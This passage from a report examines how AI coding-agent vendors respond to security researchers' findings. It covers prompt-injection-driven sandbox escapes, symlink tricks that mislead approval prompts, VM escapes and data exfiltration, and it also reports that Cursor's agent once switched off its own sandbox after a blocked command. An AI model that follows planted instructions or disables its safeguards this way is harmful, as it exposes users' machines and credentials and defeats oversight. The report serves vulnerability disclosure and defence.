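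Researchers can also lose access to the model. An AI company may suspend an account that appears to be preparing an attack, and Anthropic's safe harbour doesn't mention account suspension. In a related case, a coding agent flagged a Trend Micro writer's attempts to develop an exploit as a possible policy violation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to protect good-faith researchers from suspension as well as lawsuits.

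A second proposal from Longpre and colleagues (2025), *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, covers more of the process. It recommends standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and better ways to pass a report to every company it concerns. The paper uses "flaw" more broadly than security teams use "vulnerability", so that people can also report harmful or unreliable behaviour.

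The recommendation on passing reports along would help most with findings like Wiz's GhostApproval, which affected six coding assistants. Researchers now have to find the right contact at each company and explain the problem each time, and the first vendor to publish a fix may reveal the flaw in the others' products. A shared channel could let the vendors agree on a date to publish their fixes, but it would also give more people the details before a fix exists, which increases the risk of a leak. The proposal would have done less for Guan, whose reports reached the right company. He wanted Anthropic to tell its users, and a better reporting form can't compel a vendor to do that.

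### The EU's reporting duties

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some disclosure compulsory. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including online services that a product needs to work. Commercial coding and desktop agents that people install on their computers appear to be covered. The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

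A manufacturer that becomes aware that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents that affect a product.

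The duty applies only where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. The Act's preamble states that manufacturers don't have to notify authorities of vulnerabilities that good-faith researchers discover. Guan's and Pillar's findings would therefore not have triggered a report unless someone had also used them in an attack. Their published accounts describe only tests.

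A later part of the Act comes closer to what Guan wanted. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected product, the severity and what users should do. They may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the fix. They will also need a policy on coordinated disclosure. These duties will apply to products that reach the market from that date and to older products that change substantially. Whether they apply to an older agent that updates every few days may depend on which updates regulators consider substantial.

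## When does an isolation weakness count as a vulnerability?

A weakness counts as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker do something that the product's stated limits should prevent. The hard part is deciding which attackers those limits cover and how much responsibility passes to a user who clicks "approve". Each vendor makes these decisions in its threat model. If the published part is vague, a researcher may not learn what the vendor decided until it rejects a report.

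### GhostApproval

In February and March 2026, Wiz reported the same weakness to six vendors and got very different responses. The weakness involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A program that writes to a symbolic link normally changes the file that the link points to. In the tests, a project contained a link that was named like an ordinary settings file but pointed outside the project, for example to the list of keys that allow remote login to the computer. The project's README asked for a change to the "settings", and an agent that followed the README changed the outside file instead, which could give an attacker lasting access to the computer.

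Users had little chance of noticing that a link led to a different file. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked for approval but showed the link's name instead of its destination. Claude Code's model had identified the real file in its reasoning, but the prompt showed only the harmless name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo or reject the edit. Augment didn't ask the user anything, and it also read files through links. In one test, it found fake cloud credentials outside the project and displayed them in the chat.

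The table shows the severity in Wiz's account and the position when Wiz published on 8 July 2026.

| Product | Severity | Vendor's ruling | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | High | Accepted; CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | Critical | Accepted; CVE under consideration | Deployed on 22 May |
| Cursor | Critical | Accepted; CVE-2026-50549 | Version 3.0 |
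| Augment | Critical | Acknowledged, no ruling | None announced |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | Critical | Acknowledged, no ruling | None announced |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Disputed | Refused as outside the threat model | Later versions resolve links and warn the user |

The official scores are also high. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the Amazon flaw at 8.5 in *CVE-2026-12958* (2026), and the CVE Program lists Cursor's at 9.3 in *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that there was no evidence of attackers using the weakness.

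Three of the six vendors treated the weakness as a vulnerability and fixed it. Wiz, which Google owns, says most of the vendors did, but that is true only if you count just the four that gave a ruling. This is some evidence about industry practice, but Anthropic could still be right about its own product.

Anthropic replied within a day that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". Wiz found that versions of Claude Code from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files, but Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report, after an internal review.

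The public evidence doesn't establish when Anthropic added the warning. Anthropic's release notes for 2.1.32 don't mention it, and Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. But release notes can omit changes, and the warning may have covered only some links. If Anthropic's date is right, Wiz did not prompt the change. But Anthropic had already decided that users should see this information, which is hard to reconcile with a ruling that makes them responsible for the consequences. Still, a vendor can add a protection without accepting that the product was defective before.

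### When the attacker already has access

Vendors have a strong case for refusing a report if the attacker must already be able to run programs as the user. Such malware can read the user's documents and tamper with almost any application, including the agent. A vendor that accepted one such report would have to accept many others, because malware can interfere with a program in so many ways, and only the operating system can stop it. Anthropic gave this reason for declining Armadin's report of an attack on Cowork, which began with code running on the host.

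However, vendors also use the argument when the attacker has only put text or files where the agent will find them. The security firm Mindgard reported that an attacker could make Cursor run code by placing a malicious program, named like Git, in a project's top folder. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said this was outside the scope of its bug bounty. It said that customers choose which repositories, web content and MCP servers to bring in, and that problems caused by malicious inputs already present generally don't qualify. Cursor admitted that it had not followed up with the researcher promptly. According to The Stack, the researchers said the flaw had gone unpatched for seven months.

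Cursor's position has a reasonable basis. Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to hostile text, so a vendor that counted every successful prompt injection as a vulnerability would have one it could never close. The customer also has more control than the vendor over what the agent reads.

That justifies refusing a report that shows only a model following malicious instructions, but not one that shows those instructions getting past a sandbox, because a sandbox exists to limit the damage after the model has gone wrong. If malicious input always put a report out of scope, no prompt injection could count as evidence of a sandbox vulnerability, and the vendor would be promising only that the sandbox contains mistakes the model makes on its own.

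One test is to compare what the attacker could do before and after using the flaw. Armadin's attacker could already read the user's files and mainly gained somewhere to hide. By contrast, someone who has written a web page or a README can't normally run anything on the reader's computer. If a flaw in the agent lets them do so, the sandbox has failed to contain the access they started with, as it should have.

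### Cursor's reversal over DuneSlide

Cursor first rejected and then accepted reports of two sandbox escapes that met this test. Ravia (2026) describes in *DuneSlide* how his team at the security company Cato Networks found them. In the first, the model could choose a working folder outside the project, and the sandbox then allowed writes there. In the second, Cursor tried to work out where a link led before writing to it, but if that failed, it used the link's own location inside the project instead and allowed the write.

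Both attacks could begin with hostile text in a web search result or in a reply from an MCP server. The user only had to make an ordinary request. Cursor ran sandboxed commands without approval by default, so the user saw no approval prompt.

Cato reported the flaws on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. Ravia objects that the server could be a standard integration, such as the official one for the project-management service Linear. In that case, the customer has chosen a reputable tool, and the attacker only needs to get text into what that tool returns.

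Cato appealed to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened both reports. Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed the two flaws, though Cursor didn't confirm the link fix to Cato until 1 June. Both flaws received CVE numbers on 5 June. According to Ravia, each has a severity score of 9.8.

The account of the first rejection comes from Cato, but public records support the outcome. The CVE Program describes the attacker in the link flaw as a "malicious agent" that needs only a harmless request from the user. The advisory for the working-folder flaw, which Rapid7 reproduces, is based on the same assumption.

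Cursor had used this assumption before it rejected Cato's reports. In its advisory for an earlier escape through Git settings, which Intruder reproduces, Cursor named the attacker as "a malicious agent (ie prompt injection)". RedGem's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks_CVE-2026-26268* (2026) dates the record to 13 February, ten days before the rejection. The staff who first handled Cato's reports therefore probably applied a narrower threat model than the one in Cursor's advisories.

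The reversal did not produce a clear rule. In its reply to Mindgard, Cursor again listed MCP servers among the inputs customers are responsible for. A researcher who read only that reply might conclude that DuneSlide was out of scope, even though Cursor had treated it as critical and fixed it. The two positions would be compatible if Cursor meant that malicious input counts only when it defeats the sandbox, but in that case Cursor should tell researchers.

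Wiz and Cato cite the same CVE number for their link findings in Cursor, but Wiz's victim clicked to accept an edit, while Cato's saw no request. The official description matches Cato's version, which was easier to judge because nobody could argue that the user had agreed.

### When the user trusted the folder or approved the action

Anthropic did not count GhostApproval as a vulnerability because the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and later approved the edit. Its documentation also makes users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them.

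There are good reasons to hold users partly responsible for the projects they approve. Running a hostile project's tests can cost a developer control of the computer even when no agent is involved. Coding tools have to run code, so somebody must decide which projects are safe, and the user usually knows more than the vendor about where a project came from. If approval never transferred any responsibility to the user, a vendor could protect itself only by blocking ordinary work.

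But an approval covers only the action described in the prompt. A user who agreed to change a project's settings did not agree to change the list of keys that can log in to the computer. A careful user might have wondered why a login key belonged in a settings file, which counts a little in Anthropic's favour. Still, the program can instantly look up where a link leads, while the user would have to think to check each file by hand.

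Consent also has to come before the action. Augment never asked for approval, and Amazon Q and Windsurf asked too late, so user approval could not excuse those three products. Penligent makes a similar point about settings that take effect before the user has trusted a folder. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it fixed a security issue of this kind in Claude Code in February 2026.

Anthropic told users in a 2025 version of its documentation that Claude Code could not modify files in parent folders and that this created "a clear security boundary". In another version, it added an exception for explicit permission. GhostApproval breaks both versions of the promise, because nobody explicitly permitted the change to the outside file.

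Anthropic now describes the boundary more modestly, as a permission prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code requires approval before its file tools read or write outside the starting folder, but a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user can. GhostApproval would probably break even this weaker guarantee, because Claude Code's only prompt was about a file that appeared to be inside the folder. By the standard in its own documentation, Anthropic should have accepted the report, though it could fairly have rated the flaw as less severe than one that needs no approval.

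#### What trusting a folder covers

Anthropic doesn't treat a decision to trust a folder as consent to everything inside it. In March 2026, the company fixed a trust dialog that had silently enabled every MCP server listed in a project, so that users would again see a separate prompt for each one.

Anthropic has also accepted reports of attacks that start from a hostile project. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes how a malicious repository could make Claude Code's editing tool overwrite a file the sandbox protected, without the usual request for permission to write outside the project. Anthropic rated this 7.7 out of 10. According to CodeAnt AI, the company gave the same score and a bounty to a finding in which a sandboxed command planted settings in a neighbouring project that the user already trusted.

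These rulings suggest that Anthropic accepts a report when no prompt covered the harmful write and rejects it when the user approved a misleading prompt. This standard is consistent, but it gives a vendor credit for displaying a prompt even if the prompt is wrong.

Amazon applied a stricter standard to its own product. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers the link flaw and a second flaw, in which opening a hostile project could run commands from its configuration files. AWS assigned the second flaw a CVE number and fixed it, even though the attack works only if the user trusts the project when asked.

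#### A harder case

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes an attack for which the vendors have a better defence. A hostile project gets the agent to request permission for a shell command that appears to copy a video. The copy follows a link and replaces the agent's own settings, and the attacker's code runs when the agent next starts. Adversa, a security company, reported this to six vendors:

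- Anthropic ruled it out of scope, citing an exclusion for links and aliased commands that bypass permission prompts, as well as the user's trust in the folder.
- Google called it a self-attack by a single user and said that explicit approval was intended behaviour.
- OpenAI called it theoretical, because the user had approved the copy.
- Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links.
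- GitHub and xAI had not responded when Adversa published its findings.

SecurityWeek reported the same responses from the five companies that Adversa had contacted before it added Codex.

In SymJack, unlike in GhostApproval, the prompt displayed the exact command. For five of the six products, the settings file was also inside the project, so the write stayed inside the workspace. Anthropic now warns that an approved command can write anywhere. Under that wording, the attack does not violate any promise about the workspace boundary.

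But the vendors' answer on consent is weaker. Several of them give an agent's settings special protection because a change there can run code later, and users couldn't tell from the command that it would replace those settings. Adversa AI rightly argues that displaying a prompt is different from obtaining informed consent. Whether the attack is also a vulnerability depends on whether the vendor promised to protect the settings from commands the user approves.

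Adversa later found that Claude Code 2.1.129 gave clearer warnings about some of these writes. But for one settings file in the project, the new warning still named the link instead of the file it pointed to.

Consent means least when no person reads the approval prompt. Companies run coding agents on servers that automatically build and test proposed changes, and many turn off approvals there so the work doesn't stall. Adversa warns that a stranger could then trigger the attack by submitting a change, without anyone clicking anything. A vendor could reply that the company chose to turn off approvals, which is fair if the vendor has made clear that the prompts were the only protection.

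### Google's downgrade of attacks through hostile projects

The two flaws that Pillar found in Antigravity were the permissive macOS profile and the task list that runs when a project reopens. Google classed both as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. According to Cohen and colleagues, Google's reason in the macOS case was that the attack required social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing hidden instructions.

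This is easier to defend than a refusal, because Google conceded that the boundary had failed and disputed only how much it mattered. Engineers have to fix some flaws before others, and an attack that works against every user is more urgent than one that needs a developer to open the wrong project, the model to follow instructions inside it and, in the macOS case, several particular settings.

Pillar answers that agents routinely read untrusted material. Cohen and colleagues are persuasive about how often hostile text could reach a model, but less persuasive about how often the model would obey it, because they give no success rate. Google published no estimate either, so outsiders can't tell whether the downgrade was the right size.

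Trust in a repository is also weak evidence that an attack is unlikely, because developers grant it routinely, as Weizman objected over EMBRACE. A developer may also have good reason to trust a project's owners while knowing nothing about a stranger who files a bug report. Google fixed GhostApproval, Wiz's attack, which also requires the developer to work on a hostile project. That attack may have seemed easier to carry out, but a developer's trust in the project can't explain why Google treated it differently.

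### When the weakness needs a second flaw

Some reports describe a weakness that does no harm unless something else fails too. Vendors build several layers of protection because they expect each layer to have gaps. If every gap counted as a vulnerability, engineers could spend their time on attacks that no one can complete before fixing one that works. The other flaw may also be in software the vendor doesn't control. Anthropic declined the report of SharedRoot, the escape from Cowork's virtual machine, saying the flaw was in Linux.

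For an agent's sandbox, though, the "other flaw" is usually that the model followed a hostile instruction, and vendors offer sandboxes because models sometimes do that. A vendor that closes a sandbox report because the attack needs prompt injection is relying on the model to resist the attacks that the sandbox was meant to contain. If the people responsible for the model also assume that the sandbox will contain its mistakes, neither they nor the people responsible for the sandbox have a reason to fix the problem.

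Suppose a persistent attacker's prompt injections succeeded 5–6% of the time, as they did against Claude Opus 4.7 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and the sandbox failed every time. The attacker would then escape the sandbox in about one case in 18. A working sandbox would contain those same successful injections. The benchmark may not predict any particular attack, but the example shows why needing prompt injection to exploit a flaw is a reason to lower its severity, not a good reason to close the report.

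People also misjudge which combinations will work, as CAISI's testers at first did with their two flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

A vendor may reasonably treat a layer as optional if it has told users not to rely on it. Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is not an isolation boundary, so a harmful command that gets past it is not in itself an isolation failure. The sandbox is off by default, but people turn it on because Anthropic offers it as protection, so Anthropic was right to rate Jha's finding as serious.

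The same goes for rules that users write themselves. In 2025, Anthropic issued an advisory for CVE-2025-59829, a flaw in which Claude Code failed to account for links when it applied a user's list of forbidden files, according to Miggo. The mistake resembles the one in GhostApproval, but the promise was clearer because the user had named the files that Claude Code must not touch.

### What would make these disputes decidable

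An outsider could settle most of these disputes if vendors published the isolation boundary, the attacker they assume and what they exclude. The table gives a made-up example of such a statement for a coding agent and applies it to the cases above.

| What the vendor publishes | Invented example | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The agent's file tools change nothing outside the project unless the user approves a prompt that names the file's real location. Sandboxed commands can't write outside the project at all. | GhostApproval and DuneSlide both cross the boundary |
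| Assumed attacker | The attacker may control any text or file that the agent reads, but can't already run programs on the host. | DuneSlide is in scope; Armadin's attack is not |
| Exclusions | The vendor doesn't protect users from shell commands they approve after seeing the full text, even if a command follows a link. | SymJack is out of scope when a person approves the copy |

A vendor could choose different terms. To cover SymJack, for example, it could promise that no command will change the agent's settings unless a prompt discloses the change. Researchers might still think the terms too weak, but they could criticise them before spending weeks on a report, and customers could compare vendors' terms before choosing a product.

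Exclusions need precise wording. Adversa read Anthropic's exclusion for links as covering shortcuts that developers create for themselves, not links that an attacker plants in a project. Anthropic's reviewers read it more broadly, and Adversa accepts that the programme's text supports either reading. Stating whether the exclusion depends on who created the link would have resolved the disagreement.

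The Pwn2Own Berlin rules show that this level of detail is possible. They excluded misleading displays only when these were unrelated to permission prompts, which implies that a misleading permission prompt like the one in GhostApproval could count.

Vendors should also decide whether a product is defective separately from whether a bounty covers the report. Cursor's reply to Mindgard was about what its bounty covers. A company can decline to pay for a type of report and still fix the flaw and warn its users, but a researcher who hears only "out of scope" can't tell whether it will.

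Each statement needs a date and a product version, so that a vendor judges a report by the promise in force when the researcher tested the product. Otherwise, a company could answer a report by weakening the promise. Anthropic made its documentation more accurate when it replaced "a clear security boundary" with a description of a permission prompt, and nothing suggests the change was a response to Wiz. But someone who read only the older text might still expect Claude Code to keep every write inside the project. Shell commands are limited at the operating-system level only if the user turns on the sandbox.

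## What do vendors change after outsiders find a flaw?

Vendors mostly fix the specific flaw a researcher reported. Less often, they rule out every flaw of the same kind, change a default so fewer people are at risk, or leave the product unchanged and document the limitation.

OpenAI patched a single flaw that let Codex run a Git command outside its sandbox. Techzine reported that Codex had judged the command by name alone and that version 0.95.0 corrected this. Anthropic targeted a whole class of flaws by stopping Claude Code from reading any project settings until the user had trusted the folder. In July 2026 it also changed a default, and new Cowork sessions began to run on Anthropic's servers instead of the user's computer. It documented another limit by telling administrators that their security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture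 overview* advises companies that depend on such monitoring to account for this before adopting the product.

### When a report deserves the credit

The best evidence that a report led to a change is the vendor's own acknowledgement. In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic says a third party's finding led it to add a proxy that stops files from leaving Cowork through Anthropic's own address. The attack Anthropic describes matches PromptArmor's.

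An advisory that identifies the flaw and the fixed version is also good evidence. Exploit Intel's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*, a public record of Cursor's hook flaw, links to Cursor's advisory and lists version 3.0.0 as the fix.

If a vendor publishes its code, anyone can check whether a change matches a report, but they also need to check which came first. Anthropic's fix for the wildcard flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox matches what Guan reported, but Anthropic published it a week before he wrote, so his report can't have caused the fix.

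An outside report may also be only partly responsible for a change. According to danusminimus, Cursor responded to the report on its trusted shell commands by saying it had two major initiatives underway. The published timeline doesn't show whether they began before the report, so the report may have started the work, sped it up or merely confirmed that Cursor needed it.

Without an acknowledgement, an advisory or a matching code change, a later release shows only that the change came after the report.

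### The failures Anthropic admits

Anthropic's post lists four risks that the company missed. Outside researchers found two of them.

| What Anthropic missed | Who raised it | What Anthropic changed | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user trusted the folder | Outside researchers | Claude Code waits for the user's answer | Whether the project deserves trust |
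| A user can paste in a malicious prompt | Anthropic's own testers | The post describes no product change | Where the prompt came from, and which files and addresses to block |
| Files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's address | An outside researcher | A proxy accepts only the session's own token | Which folders and documents to give Cowork |
| Security software can't see into Cowork's virtual machine | Companies considering Cowork | Administrators can export event logs | Whether logs that arrive afterwards are enough |

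Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a project to review someone's proposed change. The project's settings defined a hook, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

Anthropic delayed reading and running all of the project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt, rather than only blocking hooks at startup. This should also protect against attacks through kinds of setting that nobody has attacked yet. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and accepting connections from the same computer as they would a request from the internet.

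But the rule covers only what Claude Code itself reads, and GitSpawn, published in September, attacked coding agents through settings that Git reads. The rule also doesn't protect a user who accepts the prompt without looking at the project.

Anthropic concluded from the internal exercise with the pasted prompt that only limits on file and network access would have protected the employee's credentials. Claude Code's default settings don't impose those limits on shell commands, so users have to set them up themselves.

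After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team added a unique string to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Anthropic's fix for the leak through its own address covered more than the reported attack. The new proxy rejects an attacker's key and also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the attacker. This suggests that the engineers looked for other ways to misuse the permitted address instead of just blocking file uploads.

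The post covers only the failures Anthropic chose to describe. It omits the two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox that Lyons covered the same month, although Anthropic had already patched both. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* retells the post's incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm that the repairs work.

### Cowork's move to the cloud

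Anthropic announced Cowork for phones and the web on 7 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). Anthropic also made cloud execution the default, Notebookcheck reported. Each cloud session runs in its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends.

This removes a serious risk to the user's computer. Unlike in SharedRoot, an attacker who gained root access in a cloud session would not find the Mac's whole disk attached. Anthropic says the cloud sandbox also can't contact addresses on a customer's private network.

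The cloud design also checks outgoing traffic with a proxy outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reconfigure it. In its description of this proxy, Anthropic mentions a list of permitted destinations but doesn't say whether the proxy rejects uploads to another person's Anthropic account. PromptArmor's attack would therefore be worth repeating in a cloud session.

The agent can still act on the user's computer while the desktop app is open. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session can then use local files, local MCP servers, the Chrome browser and "computer use", in which the model operates the desktop itself. File access covers only the folders the user has connected, and the app checks each request against the user's permissions. An agent that follows a hostile instruction could still damage or leak documents in those folders.

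Cowork's access to the browser may expose more than its access to files. The Cloud Security Alliance warns in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that Cowork uses the user's own Chrome browser, with its cookies and logged-in accounts. Anthropic blocks banking sites by default, but not healthcare portals, cloud consoles or password managers. The Alliance also says web search and web fetches bypass Cowork's network rules, but Anthropic says web fetches in local sessions follow the organisation's network settings. The product may have changed, or the two organisations may be describing different controls, so an administrator who relies on those rules should test them.

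Moving to the cloud also sends more data to Anthropic, because its servers process any local file that a cloud session opens. Anthropic already received whatever the model read, but code in the local virtual machine could, for example, add up a large spreadsheet and send the model only the total. In a cloud session, Anthropic receives the spreadsheet too. Anthropic says it doesn't train Claude on data from Team and Enterprise customers.

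Cloud sessions also share a memory with the user's chats, while local sessions don't use memory. In May, Anthropic warned that a hostile instruction saved in an agent's memory would load again each time the agent started. The move to the cloud therefore adds a place where such an instruction could remain after a Cowork task ends.

Cloud agents can also expose access tokens to theft, as Rapid7's record of the flaw in Cursor's cloud agent shows. Anthropic reduces this risk by keeping tokens for connected services out of the sandbox, which receives only session tokens that expire within hours.

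#### Whether SharedRoot prompted the move

Accomplish AI published SharedRoot on 23 July, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report and then released a version of Cowork that ran in the cloud by default. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* calls this a partial mitigation, which fairly describes the effect but doesn't show why Anthropic made the change.

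Anthropic hasn't publicly linked the new default to SharedRoot. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* gives two reasons for the change, neither about security. Work can continue after someone closes their laptop, and they can follow it from a phone. The news coverage doesn't say when Accomplish AI sent its private report, so Anthropic may already have had it when it announced the change. But the public evidence doesn't show that SharedRoot led to the new default.

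The local version still exists. On Pro and Max plans, it runs only tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026, but companies can turn off cloud sessions and keep local ones. The Next Web says people who use the local version should stop ordinary accounts in the virtual machine from creating private environments, share fewer folders and restrict how the virtual machine attaches them. A company that stays local to keep its documents private therefore has to strengthen the local boundary itself.

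### What Cursor 3.0 fixed

Cursor released version 3.0 on 2 April 2026, after several research teams had reported ways out of its sandbox. Public records and the researchers' accounts connect the release to four flaws. Pillar reported two, involving hooks and renamed Git folders. The two DuneSlide flaws were errors in choosing the working folder and checking links. Wiz had also reported the link-checking error.

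armor1, in *NomShub*, adds a three-stage attack on Macs that the security company Straiker disclosed in January. The evidence for this fix is weaker because it comes from a blog and not from Cursor.

The records for the hook and DuneSlide flaws describe each mistake and name the version that fixed it, so outside testing can be credited with several of the changes in Cursor 3.0. But the mistakes were separate, and the records show that Cursor fixed them with several patches released together. They don't describe a redesign, such as a new sandbox or a single rule that would prevent all of these mistakes.

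Cursor's release notes open with a new interface for running many agents at once, and a reader who stopped there would have thought the update was optional. The CVE Program published the record of the link flaw on 25 June, 84 days after the release. A short delay is reasonable, but some companies put off major versions, especially ones with a new interface, and until then they had no official record of this flaw as a reason to update quickly. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) reported on 1 July that every version before 3.0 was affected.

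After version 3.0, Forever Security found that Cursor's agent could respond to a blocked command by switching off the sandbox and trying again. Cursor patched the flaw in October.

### Whether repairs last

Researchers have repeatedly found a flaw of the same class after a vendor fixed the first one.

| Product | Earlier repair | Later flaw | What the repair missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Protected Git's settings (version 2.5) | Git data in a folder with another name | Git doesn't need the usual folder name |
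| Codex | Checked a Git command's options (0.95.0) | A marker that PowerShell interpreted differently | The checker and the shell could disagree |
| Claude Code, desktop version | Stopped a script in the preview from reading files | The script used a background worker instead | The limit didn't cover everything a page starts |
| Claude Code | Applied a user's list of forbidden files to links (2025) | GhostApproval's misleading prompt | Approval prompts also have to follow links |

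Cursor's trusted shell commands may be another example. Cursor released a fix in January 2026 after danusminimus's report. armor1 says NomShub, which Cursor patched in April, also used commands built into the shell. But NomShub had two other stages, so the April patch may have dealt with those.

A narrow patch blocks one route but leaves the developers' mistaken assumption in place. Intruder reports that the Git fix in Cursor 2.5 still assumed the settings would be in a folder called .git. Other researchers and attackers can also compare the versions before and after a published fix to find the developers' mistake, then look for a similar route that the new check doesn't cover.

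The table can't show how often fixes fail, because researchers look more closely at places where someone has already found a flaw, and people rarely report fixes that work.

A narrow patch can still be the right first step, as long as the vendor doesn't stop there. If attackers could soon exploit a flaw, users need the known route closed immediately, even if engineers spend another three months on the design.

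### Repairs that cover more than one attack

A regression test repeats an old attack automatically on every new version, so the vendor finds out if a later change brings the flaw back. A test that repeats only the researcher's exact steps can miss variations of the attack, just as a narrow patch can. For the link flaw in Cursor, useful tests would also try links to missing files, links to folders that the program can't read, and links that lead to other links. In each case, the program should refuse to write outside the project.

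Vendors can also turn their own security claims into tests. An automated test could check Anthropic's claim about which folders are accessible from Cowork's virtual machine by logging in to the machine as root and looking for any other file from the Mac. The test would have failed on the first version that shared the whole disk, without anyone having to discover SharedRoot. It has to be designed as if the attacker already controls the virtual machine, because a test from an ordinary account would have found nothing wrong.

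Rules that deny everything by default protect against attacks that nobody thought to test. Anthropic's proxy, for example, rejects every key except the session's own, so it doesn't need a list of attackers' keys.

Such a rule also has to hold when the program gets an empty or confusing answer. Claude Code once treated an empty list of permitted domains as permission to contact any domain. Cursor allowed a write when it couldn't determine where a link led. Refusing the action in such cases would interrupt some legitimate work, but it would have prevented both flaws.

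#### SideKernel and small virtual machines

Another approach is to assume that the agent will take over its whole environment and to keep that environment small. Prasakis designed SideKernel this way for Claude Code on the Mac. Each session starts a new, stripped-down virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. SideKernel shares the current project folder with the virtual machine, and the user has to approve any other file the agent requests. Unlike in SharedRoot, root access inside the virtual machine therefore shouldn't give the agent access to the rest of the disk.

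The user's Claude credentials also stay outside the virtual machine. A proxy on the Mac adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent can use the account without having access to the password or key. The one exception is a first login inside the sandbox. After that login, SideKernel moves the credentials to the Mac's password store and deletes them from the virtual machine.

Prasakis measured how convenient sandboxes were rather than how fast they ran. His survey included 33 current or former sandbox users. Their most common complaints were having to set everything up again and getting network connections to work (8 people each), followed by sharing files (7). He turned these complaints into 23 tests of whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do a task.

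| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis built SideKernel, wrote the tests and graded the results, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. A sandbox passed if a feature existed, even if it was awkward to use. He didn't measure how long SideKernel takes to start, how much memory it uses or how much it slows a large build. Four of the 33 users complained that their sandbox was slow, so these figures could matter to adoption.

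SideKernel gives up some protection for convenience. It automatically makes network services that start inside the virtual machine available on the Mac, and Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. Users can block internet access, but they can't yet allow only chosen addresses. Even when access is blocked, the virtual machine can contact Anthropic's address, which PromptArmor used to get files out of Cowork. Prasakis doesn't describe a check that would reject an attacker's key.

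SideKernel shares the project folder with the Mac, so if the user's editor still ran the project files, SideKernel also wouldn't stop the escapes through them that Cohen and colleagues described.

SideKernel has had no formal security review and doesn't yet record what the agent does. Prasakis has tested it on only two kinds of Mac processor and one version of macOS. Because the virtual machine runs Linux, developers of native Mac applications would need a different sandbox to test them.
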